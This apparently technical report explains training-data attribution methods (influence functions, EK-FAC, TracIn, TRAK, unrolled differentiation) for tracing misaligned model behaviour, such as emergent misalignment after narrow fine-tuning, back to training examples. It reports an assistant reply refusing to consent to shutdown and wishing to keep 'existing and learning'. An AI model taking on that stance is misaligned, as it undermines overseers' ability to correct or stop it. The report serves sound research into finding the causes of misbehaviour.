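# Training-data attribution for misaligned behaviour in language and vision-language models

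## What it means to trace a behaviour to training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given behaviour of a model. Researchers use it to debug models, to select training data and to find out why a model gives answers that its developers did not want. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, for example, Gulati and Raval (2026) took Gemma3-4B, a small model that accepts images and text and answers in text, and trained it further on 1,500 examples in which the answers drew racial stereotypes from photographs of faces. The model then gave harmful answers about ordinary pictures unrelated to the faces. A developer of such a model would want to know which of the 1,500 examples caused the harmful answers, and whether a handful caused most of them.

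### A question about a different training run

All 1,500 examples took part in the training, so "which examples did it" needs a more exact meaning. The usual one is counterfactual: how would the behaviour differ if a given example had been absent, or had counted for more? Anthropic's *Tracing model outputs to the training data* (2023) puts the question in terms of adding a copy of the example to the dataset. Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, put it in terms of taking the example away. Write D for the training set, z for one example in it, θ(D) for the parameters (the model's adjustable numbers, also called weights) that training on D produces, and φ for the target measure, a number that stands for the behaviour and rises as the behaviour becomes more likely. Then

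influence of z = φ(θ(D)) − φ(θ(D without z)).

If a model answers 45% of a set of test questions harmfully, and would have answered 44% of them harmfully if trained without the example z, the influence of z is one percentage point. Influence is positive when the example increases the behaviour and negative when it reduces it. The same definition applies to a group of examples if the whole group is removed at once.

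Removing an example and giving it extra weight can lead to different answers about its influence. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, point out that an influence depends on three choices: the measure of behaviour, the change made to the example, and the training process that turns this change into a new model. They tested this on a simple classifier of clothing images, small enough for them to compute each quantity accurately instead of estimating it. The two changes ranked the examples differently, and there was almost no approximation that could explain the difference. "The most influential example" is therefore defined only once all three choices are fixed. Methods for large models mostly use extra weight, so the influence score is the estimated change in φ per unit of extra weight on one example.

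### Leave-one-out retraining and its price

The removal version has an exact procedure, at least in principle, called leave-one-out retraining. The first step is to train the model on the full dataset and measure φ. The next is to delete one example, retrain from the same starting point with the same recipe, and measure φ again. That example is then restored, and the second step is repeated for each of the others. The method has a long history in statistics, as Zhang, Han and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards Unified Attribution in Explainable AI, Data-Centric AI, and Mechanistic Interpretability*. Its main limitation is that it requires retraining the model for every data point, which means 1,501 training runs for the faces.

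That figure is too low, because training is partly random. A number called the seed determines the model's random initial values and the random order of the examples, so two runs on identical data with different seeds yield somewhat different models. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (2026) therefore treats the output of any one run as an expected value plus noise. An investigator who compares one run with z against one run without it may be measuring mostly that noise. The remedy is to repeat every run with several seeds and average the results.

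In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned text-only models on 5,900 examples of bad advice. For each altered version of the data, they trained 12 models, using four initialisations and three orderings. Leave-one-out retraining with 12 models per version would take 5,901 × 12 = 70,812 runs.

Even 12 seeds would almost certainly be too few to detect the typical effect of deleting one example. When Paulo and colleagues deleted a random fifth of the data, about 1,180 examples, the rate of misaligned answers barely changed, so the typical effect of deleting one must be a minute fraction of a percentage point. They estimated each model's rate from 440 sampled answers. At a rate near 45%, sampling alone gives a standard error of roughly 2.4 points, if the answers are treated as independent. Some single examples may matter far more than the typical one,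 but searching for them by deleting one example at a time would produce too many false alarms to be useful.

Direct attempts at leave-one-out retraining have stayed small because measuring each removal takes many training runs. In *LoRIF*, Li, Le and colleagues (2026) used GPT2-small, a text model with 124 million parameters, and a training set of only 1,024 passages. They removed 50 of the passages, one at a time, and trained with 50 seeds for each removal and for the full data, which took 2,550 runs. Covering all 1,024 passages would have taken 51,250. Mlodozeniec and colleagues used an even smaller setup, a network trained on a standard tabular dataset about concrete. On individual runs, the predicted and actual effects of removing one example were almost uncorrelated, but when they averaged over hundreds of seeds, the correlation approached 0.9. This suggests that the effect of a single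 example is real but far smaller than the variation between runs. *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* (2024) also reports that retraining noise often hides the effect of a single removal.

None of these measurements comes from a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and answers in text. The same arithmetic applies to these models, but each run takes more compute because images lengthen the input. In Gemma3-4B, each image adds 256 token-like vectors.

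Leave-one-out scores also tend to miss the effects of groups of examples, as Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) observe in *Under the Influence*, and no amount of computing power would fix this. Suppose fifty of the face examples contain the same stereotype. Deleting any one of them leaves forty-nine, so the behaviour hardly changes and all fifty receive scores near zero, although deleting them together might change it a great deal.

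Practical methods therefore estimate the counterfactual from an already trained model, without retraining it. The best-known method, the influence function, uses gradients and the curvature of the loss. Anthropic applied it in 2023 to text models of up to 52 billion parameters. To check the results, investigators can still delete a block of highly ranked examples, retrain the model, and see whether the behaviour weakens.

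### What training changes

The training loss measures how badly the model predicts the training data. For a model that writes text, it is usually the average of −log p over the tokens (words or pieces of words) of the desired answers, where p is the probability the model assigned to the right token. Developers often leave out the tokens of the user's question so that only the answer counts. The gradient of the loss lists its slope with respect to each parameter. Each training step moves the parameters a short way against the gradient, which lowers the loss. An example therefore affects the model through the gradient of its loss, and methods that avoid retraining begin by comparing that gradient with the gradient of φ.

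Training happens in stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a large general corpus. Fine-tuning then trains it further on a smaller, more selective set, such as model answers to users' questions. Some fine-tuning data is preference data, which pairs two answers to the same prompt and marks the better one, so that the model learns to favour answers like it. Attribution has to score the pair because the loss depends on both answers. The stage also determines how much data attribution has to consider. Fine-tuning sets like those of Paulo and colleagues hold thousands of examples, whereas a pretraining corpus can contain trillions of tokens.

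Many developers fine-tune with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes each original weight matrix and trains only an adapter, a pair of thin matrices whose product is added to the original. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-32 adapter has 262,144 parameters, one sixty-fourth of the original's roughly 16.8 million. Paulo and colleagues trained rank-32 adapters and computed gradients only for the adapter parameters, so attribution required much less computation.

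The network's parameters stay the same from one input to the next, but its activations change. Activations are the intermediate values that the network computes while it processes an input, and some attribution methods use them to define the behaviour they trace.

A vision-language model usually has three parts, which Lee, O'Neill and colleagues (2026) describe in *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales*. An image encoder turns the picture into a series of vectors, one for each patch of the image. A projector, normally a small network, converts each vector into the format the language model uses for its own tokens. The language model then processes the converted patches together with the words of the question and produces the answer. These parts can differ greatly in size. Lee and colleagues used a 50-million-parameter projector to join a 400-million-parameter encoder to a 743-billion-parameter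 language model.

Developers often freeze some of these parts, holding their parameters fixed during training. According to Lee and colleagues, most current models are made by training the encoder and the language model together, while an older recipe freezes both and trains only the projector. *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) describes two stages of training as typical, first the projector alone and then the projector with the language model.

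Attribution depends on which parameters training can change, because an example can affect the model only through those parameters. They are easy to misidentify. In the faces case, Gulati and Raval describe Gemma's image encoder as frozen, but they also report attaching LoRA adapters to all linear layers of both the vision and the language components. If the adapters were attached as reported, fine-tuning could change how the model processes pictures as well as how it words its answers, and an investigator who took gradients only from the language side would miss part of the effect.

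### Two meanings of misalignment

In this report, misaligned behaviour means output that a model's developers or users would reject as harmful, deceptive, biased or false. The term applies whether or not the model has hidden aims.

Emergent misalignment is a special case in which a model misbehaves broadly after fine-tuning on bad examples from one narrow domain. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025, when text models they had fine-tuned to write insecure code also misbehaved in conversations unrelated to programming. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) singles out the control experiment that defines the effect: the broad misbehaviour largely disappears when the same insecure code is presented in the fine-tuning data as material for a security course. The code is almost identical in the two datasets, so its content cannot be the whole explanation,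 and the implied intention behind it seems to matter. This makes it harder to find the responsible examples by reading through the data for bad content.

Emergent misalignment is also easy to confuse with a loss of refusals, in which a fine-tuned model complies with harmful requests it used to decline. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) treats the two as related but distinct failures. Its benchmark compares each fine-tuned model with the model it started from, adds a matched benign fine-tune as a control, and reports refusals separately from misaligned behaviour. An investigator also has to separate the two failures, because they require different target measures and the examples that weaken refusals may not be the ones that spread bad advice.

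In research on images, "misalignment" often refers to a text that does not fit its picture rather than to harmful behaviour. *Symbal* (2026), which studies errors in machine-written captions, counts an image and its text as misaligned if at least one stated fact describes nothing in the image. The survey *Large Vision-Language Model Alignment and Misalignment* (2025) uses the term for a poor correspondence between visual and textual representations, and lists mismatched captions among the causes. The term also has this meaning in some work on attribution, such as *Dissecting Representation Misalignment in Contrastive Learning via Influence Function* (2024), which concerns the match between images and text.

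"Image-text mismatch" is a clearer term than "misalignment" for a training pair whose caption does not describe its image. Such a pair may be harmless, as when a caption calls a spaniel a terrier. A model can also misbehave without misdescribing an image, for example by describing a person's clothes correctly and then drawing a racist conclusion. Mismatched captions do cause misaligned behaviour when they lead a model to report objects that are not in the picture, because users would reject a false answer.

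### Training examples, pixels and prompt words

More familiar methods identify the parts of an input that an answer depended on. Zhang and colleagues call this feature attribution and distinguish it from data attribution and from component attribution, which concerns the neurons and layers inside the model. One early technique covers regions of an image in turn with grey squares and records how much the output changes, producing a map of the regions that mattered. Researchers can do the same with the words of a prompt. These methods examine one answer from a trained model without changing its parameters.

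In the faces case, such a map might show that a harmful answer depended on a man's jacket. It could not show which training examples had made jackets matter, so the developer would not know what to delete. Data attribution ranks training examples, but the ranking does not by itself show which part of the new picture set off the answer. *Cross-Modal Latent Influence* (2026) tries to combine the two approaches for vision-language models, with a method that links influential training examples to particular image regions and phrases.

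### What an investigator must have

Tracing a behaviour with gradients requires the model's weights, so a hosted service that returns only text is not enough. Knowing which parameters training changed also helps greatly.

The second requirement is the training data in the form the model received it, with images, prompts and answers together. A method can rank only the examples it is given. If the real source of a behaviour lies in pretraining and the investigator has only the fine-tuning set, the method will still rank some fine-tuning example first, and the investigator cannot tell from the ranking that the real source is missing. Outsiders therefore have difficulty tracing behaviours in models with open weights but no open data. Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning public models on datasets they held in full, though their scores still cover only the fine-tuning.

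Finally, the investigator needs a way to score the behaviour. Paulo and colleagues put 44 prompts to each model, collected ten answers to each, and had a second language model, called an LLM judge, rate every answer from 0 to 9 for how well it accorded with human values. They counted anything below 3 as misaligned. These ratings are enough to compare two finished models, but they apply to text that has already been written and don't provide a gradient with respect to the weights of the model that wrote it. The investigator still has to find a differentiable function φ that rises when the judge would rate the answers lower.

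## Computing how much a training example influenced an output

The simplest φ is the log-probability that the model gives to one unwanted output, such as a particular piece of harmful advice in reply to a particular question. This quantity has a gradient. φ can instead be based on answers weighted by a judge's ratings, or on the strength of a concept vector (a direction in the model's activations that represents a trait), without changing the rest of the calculation. That calculation is the influence function. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s, and *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) brought it to neural networks.

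### Deriving the formula

Suppose that training finds the parameters θ* that minimise the average loss over N examples:

J(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ).

At a minimum the slope is zero in every direction, so ∇J(θ*) = 0. Now give one example z a little extra weight ε, so that training minimises J(θ) + ε L(z, θ) instead. The minimum moves to a new point θ*(ε), where the slope of the new objective is zero:

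∇J(θ*(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ*(ε)) = 0.

This holds for every small ε, so the left-hand side does not change as ε changes, and its derivative with respect to ε is zero too. At ε = 0 that derivative is

H (dθ*/dε) + ∇L(z, θ*) = 0,

where H is the Hessian of J, the matrix of second derivatives that describes the curvature. Solving for the movement of the parameters gives dθ*/dε = −H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). The chain rule then converts a movement of the parameters into a movement of φ:

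dφ/dε = ∇φᵀ (dθ*/dε) = −∇φᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z).

This is the influence score of z. An investigator can compute every factor in it from the finished model, without retraining. Each training example normally has weight 1/N in the average, so removing one means setting ε = −1/N, and the predicted change in φ is the score divided by −N. Adding a second copy means setting ε = +1/N, so the formula predicts an equal and opposite change. In real training, the two effects need not be equal and opposite.

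The rightmost factor, ∇L(z), is the direction in which the loss on z rises fastest. The minus sign is there because training on z pushes the parameters in the opposite direction. If the model already predicts z well, this gradient is small and so is the influence. Examples that the model predicts badly have large gradients, and Koh and Liang point out that outliers can therefore dominate the parameters.

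The inverse curvature H⁻¹ describes what Koh and Liang call the "resistance" of the other training points. Where the curvature is high, a small movement of the parameters would raise the loss on the rest of the data, so extra weight on z moves them very little. In a nearly flat direction, that loss barely rises, so the same extra weight moves the parameters a long way. The last factor, ∇φ, accounts for whether that movement affects the unwanted output. An example can change the model a great deal and still score zero if the change leaves φ unchanged.

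### A calculation with two examples

A model with two parameters might have curvature H = diag(4, 0.25), steep in the first direction and shallow in the second. If the loss gradient of the unwanted output is (1, 1), then ∇φ is (−1, −1), because φ is the log-probability, which is minus the loss. The two minus signs in the formula cancel, so the score of an example is (1, 1) times H⁻¹ times the example's loss gradient.

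| | Example A | Example B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss gradient | (2, 0) | (0, 0.5) |
| Gradient similarity (no curvature) | 2 | 0.5 |
| Influence function | 2 / 4 = 0.5 | 0.5 / 0.25 = 2 |
| Influence function with damping of 1 | 2 / 5 = 0.4 | 0.5 / 1.25 = 0.4 |

Gradient similarity, the plain dot product of the two gradients, scores A four times higher than B. Dividing by the curvature reverses the order, because A's large gradient is in a direction where the other data constrain the parameters, and almost nothing constrains them in the direction of B's smaller one.

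If the training set has 1,000 examples, removing B lowers the log-probability of the unwanted output by about 2/1,000 = 0.002. If the output's probability was 10%, it would fall to about 9.98%. An effect that small would be hard to detect by retraining, so investigators use the scores mainly to rank examples.

Damping adds a constant λ to the curvature in every direction. With λ = 1, the curvatures 4 and 0.25 become 5 and 1.25, and the two examples tie. As λ increases further, the differences in curvature matter less and the ranking returns to that of gradient similarity. At λ = 100, A scores nearly four times as much as B. The investigator chooses λ, so a published ranking partly reflects that choice. One common setting is a tenth of the average curvature, here about 0.21, which gives A a score of 0.47 and B a score of 1.08, so B still ranks higher.

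Koh and Liang showed the effect of leaving out the curvature in a logistic classifier that told handwritten 1s from 7s. Without H⁻¹, every training image of a 7 appeared to help the model recognise a test image of a 7, but many of those training images turned out to be harmful when H⁻¹ was included.

### What the score estimates in a neural network

The derivation assumed that the training loss has a single minimum, that training reached it, and that the curvature there is positive in every direction. Neural networks usually violate all three assumptions. A large network has more parameters than the data can determine, so many settings fit equally well and the loss is flat in some directions, which in the example above would mean dividing by zero. Developers also stop training early, to save computation or avoid overfitting, and then ∇J is not zero at the parameters they keep. Away from a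 minimum, the curvature can be negative. If the second direction had a curvature of −0.25, B would score −2, and the investigator would conclude that B strongly suppresses the unwanted output, although a training step on B makes that output more likely.

The usual repair replaces H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G. This matrix keeps the curvature of the loss with respect to the model's outputs but treats the outputs as a linear function of the parameters. For the cross-entropy loss of a language model G is never negative in any direction, and damping lifts the flat directions above zero. The working formula becomes

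−∇φᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z),

where I is the identity matrix. The result is always computable, but it no longer obviously estimates the outcome of retraining.

To find what the influence-function formula does estimate, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the difference between the formula and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. First, retraining starts from scratch and may end in another minimum, whereas the formula describes a movement away from the finished parameters. Second, the formula uses damping, which holds the parameters near their finished values, and retraining does not. Third, if training stopped early, further optimisation changes the model whether or not z is present. The other two parts are approximation errors, one from replacing a curved response with a straight line and one from solving the linear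 system imprecisely. In the neural networks they tested, these errors were small and the first three parts made up most of the difference.

Bae and colleagues concluded that the formula answers a different question accurately. They named the object it approximates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). Write θˢ for the finished parameters, whether or not training had converged, and f(θ, x) for the model's output on input x. The PBRF is the value of θ that minimises

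(1/N) Σᵢ D(f(θ, xᵢ), f(θˢ, xᵢ)) + ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2) ‖θ − θˢ‖².

D is a Bregman divergence, which measures how far the new outputs have moved from those of the finished model. With cross-entropy, minimising it amounts to training on the original inputs with the finished model's predictions as the labels. The middle term favours a slightly better fit to z (or a slightly worse one, if ε is negative), and the last term penalises distance from θˢ. When ε is zero, the finished model minimises this objective by construction, even if training stopped halfway. The derivation then works with G + λI in place of H. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which uses such scores to control a model's activations, stresses that the damped formula is exact for this quantity rather than an approximation of the older one.

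The score predicts what would happen if the finished model were nudged towards z while its other predictions were held nearly constant. Bae and colleagues compared predicted changes in test loss with measured ones on classifiers of handwritten digits. For a network with two hidden layers, the correlation was −0.55 with retraining from scratch, 0.22 with retraining from the finished parameters, and 0.98 with the PBRF. For ResNet-20, a deeper image network, the correlations were 0.09, 0.02 and 0.81. In their only language model, which had two layers, the score again differed from retraining more because the two measure different things than because of approximation errors, and early stopping contributed most to the difference.

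The match with retraining may be better than these figures suggest, because Bae and colleagues deleted 20 random examples one at a time, and noise between runs can hide the small effect of deleting a single example.

A high score is evidence that the finished model would become more prone to the unwanted output if it fitted z more closely. It is much weaker evidence that the model would never have acquired the behaviour without z, because the examples that first formed a behaviour may have only a small gradient once the model has learned them. Bae and colleagues also found that the error from the linear approximation grows sharply as more examples are removed at once, so the sum of many scores is a less reliable forecast than any single score. Even so, the PBRF has become the standard account, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, presents it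 as the answer to the original formula's poor performance in practice.

### Approximating the curvature with EK-FAC

A model with 7 billion parameters has a curvature matrix with 49 billion billion entries, which is too large for any computer to store or invert. An investigator can reduce the computation by first calculating v = (G + λI)⁻¹∇φ, a vector with one entry per parameter, and then taking its dot product with the gradient of each training example. This order applies the inverse once per behaviour rather than once per example.

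Koh and Liang computed v with iterative methods that multiply vectors by the curvature matrix without constructing it. Each step takes at least as much computation as a gradient, an accurate answer often takes thousands of steps, and the procedure must be repeated for every new φ. EK-FAC avoids this by fitting an easily inverted approximation of the curvature once per model.

The method first treats the layers as independent, which leaves one block of curvature for each weight matrix. If a layer multiplies its input activations a by a weight matrix W, and s is the gradient at the layer's output, then each weight's gradient is one entry of s times one entry of a. The exact block would hold the average product of every pair of these weight gradients, which is about 280 trillion numbers for a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix.

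An older method, K-FAC, assumes that the activations a and the output gradients s vary independently. The block then splits into two Kronecker factors, A (the average of aaᵀ) and S (the average of ssᵀ). Each has only 4,096 rows and columns, and inverting both is enough to invert the whole block.

Both factors have eigenvectors, the directions in which a matrix only stretches and does not turn. Combining each eigenvector of A with each eigenvector of S gives a set of directions for the whole layer, the Kronecker eigenbasis, along which the approximate curvature is diagonal, as it was in the two-parameter example. K-FAC takes the curvature along each direction to be the product of an eigenvalue of A and an eigenvalue of S. EK-FAC keeps the directions but throws these products away. It projects actual gradients onto each direction and uses the average of their squares as the corrected eigenvalue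 Λᵢ. After that the score is a sum of simple divisions,

score = −Σᵢ qᵢ rᵢ / (Λᵢ + λ),

where qᵢ and rᵢ are the components of ∇φ and ∇L(z) along direction i. Damping costs nothing extra, since it only adds λ to each eigenvalue.

The gradients used to fit A, S and Λ must come from tokens sampled from the model's own predictions, so that their average matches the Gauss-Newton matrix. Gradients from the real training text, which are easy to use by mistake, give a different matrix with worse properties.

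*Fast Approximate Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018) introduced EK-FAC to speed up training, and cautioned that a closer approximation of G does not guarantee a closer approximation of its inverse. In *Better Hessians Matter*, Hong and Mlodozeniec (2025) tested whether better approximations improve attribution. In a controlled classification task, they consistently gave better influence scores, and most of the loss in quality came from K-FAC's mistaken eigenvalues, which EK-FAC corrects. EK-FAC still discards interactions between layers and any correlation within a layer that does not line up with the eigenbasis. For a square weight matrix, its stored eigenvectors and eigenvalues take three times as much memory as the weights themselves.

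### Influence functions on large language models

Before 2023, the largest models to which anyone had applied influence functions were image models with 300 million parameters. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023) used EK-FAC on four pretrained text models with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. They restricted the calculation to the multilayer perceptron layers, which hold most of the parameters, and treated the attention layers as fixed. On the smallest model, they checked the scores against an approximate PBRF. EK-FAC matched it about as well as the slow iterative method did, and both matched it better than gradient similarity.

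Once the curvature was manageable, most of the computation went into the training gradients. Computing them for the whole pretraining corpus would take as much computation as pretraining did. One way to reduce this work was to preselect 10,000 passages that shared rare words with the output under study, but such a filter removes the passages that influence the model through an idea expressed in different words. The other was to compress the vectors v for many outputs so that they fit in memory together, and then use each training gradient for all of them. This let Grosse and colleagues scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, which was still only a fraction of the corpus.

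In the best-known result, the query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down and says it would like to "continue existing and learning". For the 810-million-parameter model, the top-ranked passages shared little more than a few words with the reply. One was about Anglican churches in America after the Revolution, and another was about an Israeli coalition that had no right to continue existing. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the top passage was a scene from a novel in which a spaceship's computer, Hal, pleads with a crew about to leave it behind, and the next described a man close to death in a desert. The two models differed in the same way on another query, in which the assistant rejected a deal that would trade harmlessness for helpfulness. The small model's top passage shared only the phrase "race to the bottom" with the reply. The large model's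 top passage discussed how to design objectives for a robot that explores its surroundings.

Anthropic also reported that, in larger models, English passages that had influenced the shutdown reply kept much more of their influence when the reply was translated into Korean and Turkish. Surprisingly, a passage had a noticeable influence only if phrases resembling the prompt came before phrases resembling the answer.

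These lists partly reflect selection. Grosse and colleagues usually excluded highly ranked passages whose influence was concentrated in a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant. They left open whether such passages were errors of the method or real influences. A list that makes thematic sense is therefore only suggestive evidence, especially when the implausible entries are missing.

In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the total positive influence, depending on the output. Yet for the eight outputs whose distributions were plotted for the largest model, no single passage would have raised the log-probability of the full answer by even 1. These answers seem to have come from the combined effect of very many passages. If so, deleting a few documents is unlikely to remove a behaviour from a pretrained model.

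The scores have two limits as evidence about misaligned behaviour. The replies came from a fine-tuned assistant, but Grosse and colleagues computed the scores on smaller pretrained models. The scores therefore show which passages made a reply possible before fine-tuning, but not why the fine-tuned assistant produced it. Grosse and colleagues also validated the scores only against the PBRF, not by retraining.

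Much of the later work has moved to fine-tuning, where the datasets are small enough to score in full and retraining is practical. *Usable XAI* (2024) reimplemented the method on open text models of 1.5 to 13 billion parameters, using 5,183 scientific abstracts as the training data. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) applied it to text models of 7 and 8 billion parameters fine-tuned on flawed data such as bad medical advice. Scoring 1,000 examples took 1,161 seconds. At that rate, a million examples would take about thirteen days on the same hardware, so faster methods are still worth looking for.

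### Gradient similarity, and why it sometimes suffices

The gradient-based score that needs the least computation replaces the curvature with the identity matrix, which leaves the dot product of the two gradients. The evidence on how much this worsens the results is mixed. When Grosse and colleagues ranked pretraining passages this way, the top ones bore no noticeable relation to the output, whereas EK-FAC found passages with clear overlap. In the bad-advice experiments, Paulo and colleagues found EK-FAC only slightly better than gradient similarity at choosing which examples to remove before retraining, and they used gradient similarity for most of their comparisons between models.

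The two results are less contradictory than they look. Paulo and colleagues scored a few thousand examples of similar length and style, whereas a pretraining corpus contains all sorts of text, and they judged the scores by retraining rather than by the PBRF. They also used cosine similarity, which divides the dot product by the lengths of both gradients. *Unlearning Traces the Influential Training Data of Language Models* (2024) repeats an earlier warning that some outlying examples have very large gradients, so a dot product overstates their influence. Cosine similarity corrects for this. In the two-parameter calculation it gives A and B the same score, 0.71, because each gradient points along one axis and (1, 1) lies halfway between them. This removes A's unwarranted lead but does not give B the lead it would have if the score accounted for curvature. Cosine similarity also discards differences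 in gradient size that reflect real differences in influence, so an example that the model has already learned almost perfectly can rank as high as one that still changes it.

### Checkpoints and random projection

Gradients at the end of training may say little about examples that did their work earlier. TracIn, from Pruthi, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent*, addresses this by adding up what happened at each step. If the model trains on z at step t with step size ηₜ, the parameters move by −ηₜ∇L(z), and φ changes by roughly −ηₜ∇φᵀ∇L(z). The sum over all steps that used z is its score. Storing every step is impractical, so the working version uses saved checkpoints:

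score = −Σₖ ηₖ ∇φ(θₖ)ᵀ ∇L(z, θₖ).

In the ideal version of TracIn, where each step uses a single example and the change in φ at each step is measured exactly, the scores of all the training examples add up to the total change in φ over the run. If fifty face examples carry the same stereotype, TracIn divides the credit among the steps that used them, whereas leave-one-out scores each example near zero. Pruthi and colleagues regard this as an advantage over leave-one-out when a dataset contains copies, and it is one for an investigator who wants to find the whole group.

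*Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation* (2022) points out that training on one example at a time with plain gradient descent is unrealistic for modern models. The checkpoint version is therefore a heuristic. It ignores whatever happened between checkpoints, and it counts a step's immediate effect on φ even if later training erased that effect.

The choice of checkpoints also matters. In a test on handwritten digits, Pruthi and colleagues found that a single checkpoint from the middle of training agreed better with the full step-by-step score than the last checkpoint did, because gradients shrink once the loss levels off. Paulo and colleagues used only the last checkpoint. The problem may have been milder for them because they trained for only one pass through the data, but the last checkpoint alone would be a poor choice for a model trained for many passes on a small dataset.

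Random projection instead shrinks each gradient to a much shorter vector by multiplying it by a random matrix. Dot products between the short vectors approximate those between the original gradients. *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) combines this with a correction for curvature. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around its final parameters, so that each example's gradient serves as its input features. It projects each gradient to k numbers, then applies a classical leave-one-out formula for logistic regression, which requires inverting only a k × k matrix. Finally, it averages over several models trained on random subsets of the data and sets the smallest scores to zero.

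Park and colleagues observe that, for one model, TRAK amounts to an influence function with a Gauss-Newton matrix, computed on projected gradients. On image classifiers and a small text classifier, TRAK predicted the results of retraining on random halves of the data about as well as a method that needed over 100 times as much computation. The averaging step requires more than one trained model, though Park and colleagues also allow checkpoints from a single run.

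Tong, Zou and colleagues (2026) proved in *Understanding What TRAK Gets Right and Wrong* that the linear approximation and the projection can both introduce large errors, so TRAK's ranking of training examples may differ considerably from the true one. However, examples with a large influence stay separated from those with a small influence. An investigator could therefore rely on TRAK to shortlist influential examples, but not to identify the most influential one. The main proofs assume fewer parameters than training examples, whereas fine-tuning a language model on a few thousand examples involves more parameters than examples.

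### Restricting the parameters

Computing gradients for only some of the parameters also reduces the computation and memory needed. After LoRA fine-tuning, gradients for the adapters alone cover every parameter that fine-tuning changed. Paulo and colleagues further reduced the size of the gradient vectors by randomly projecting each module's adapter gradients to 256 dimensions.

When training changed the whole network, the same restriction does lose information. Many earlier studies used only the last layer, as Pruthi and colleagues did on one of their image datasets. Grosse and colleagues found that, on average, influence is spread about evenly across a language model's layers, but the more abstract connections are concentrated in the middle ones. A last-layer score would therefore tend to favour passages that share the unwanted output's wording over those that share its idea.

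### Following the training run

Unrolling gives up the idea of a minimum altogether. It treats the whole training run as one long calculation and differentiates the final parameters with respect to the weight of an example. Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, write out the result for plain gradient descent. In the notation used here, a use of z at step t contributes

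−ηₜ ∇φ(θ_T)ᵀ [Π (I − ηₛHₛ)] ∇L(z, θₜ),

where θ_T are the final parameters, Hₛ is the curvature at step s, and the product runs over the steps after t. TracIn lacks the product in the middle, which carries the effect of the step through the rest of training. In a steep direction each later step shrinks the effect, so an example seen early leaves little trace there. In a flat direction the effect persists.

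The two-parameter model shows how influence depends on the length of training. Suppose that the gradients and curvature stay constant, every step uses the full dataset, and the step size is 0.1. After ten steps, A scores 0.50 and B scores 0.45. After a hundred steps, A still scores 0.50, but B has risen to 1.84, approaching the value of 2 that the influence function gives. B acts in a flat direction, where the parameters respond slowly, and a short fine-tuning run may end before they have responded fully. The influence function assumes that they always respond fully, which is why *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation* finds a smaller influence than the standard formula along directions of low curvature.

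Exactly unrolling a long run takes too much compute for large models, so the same work introduced SOURCE. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) explains that SOURCE divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and the curvature as constant within each. Unlike the influence function, SOURCE can account for changes in the step size and for when an example appeared, so it suits models trained in several stages.

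Trajectory methods have their own errors, in particular because most assume plain gradient descent, while developers nearly always train with AdamW, which rescales every parameter's step. They also require checkpoints from the training run, and the step-by-step versions require a record of which examples each step used. Someone who has downloaded only a finished model and its fine-tuning data has neither, and must either repeat the fine-tuning or use the influence function at the final parameters.

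## Expressing an unwanted behaviour as a measurable target

An influence score needs a target φ that changes smoothly as the model's weights change. A verdict on text, such as "the model is malicious", has no gradient with respect to the weights. The share of answers that a judge marks as misaligned is a number, but it doesn't change smoothly if the model always writes its most probable answer. A tiny change in the weights then usually leaves every answer, and so every rating, unchanged. Occasionally it changes a word and the rating jumps. The slope of the misalignment rate is therefore zero almost everywhere and undefined at the jumps.

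Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, traced how small text models learn grammar. Their benchmark counts how often a model prefers the grammatical sentence in a pair, but this count has no usable gradient because it changes in jumps. They replaced it with a margin that changes smoothly, the log-probability of the grammatical sentence minus that of the ungrammatical one.

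The choice of φ alone can reverse a ranking. In the two-parameter example above, ∇φ was (−1, −1), and the influence function scored B at 2 and A at 0.5. Suppose another investigator describes the same misbehaviour with a φ whose gradient is (−1, −0.1). With the same curvature and training gradients, A still scores 0.5, but B falls to 0.2.

### The log-probability of one bad answer

The log-probability of a bad answer y to a prompt x is a sum over the tokens of the answer:

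φ(θ) = log p(y | x) = Σₜ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Most tokens of a harmful answer are harmless. "The", "you should" and the topic words from the prompt all contribute to ∇φ.

The gradients themselves show why this favours examples with the same wording. Since each token contributes the product of an output gradient s and an input activation a, the dot product between the gradients of a training text and of the bad answer is, in any one layer,

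Σₜ Σᵤ (sₜ · s′ᵤ)(aₜ · a′ᵤ),

where t runs over the tokens of the training text and u over those of the answer. A term is large when the two texts have similar activations at some pair of positions and also require a similar change in the output. In the last layer that mostly means the same next word in a similar context. Curvature reweights these terms but does not remove them, so a training example can score highly because it discusses the same subject in the same phrases, whether or not it teaches anything harmful.

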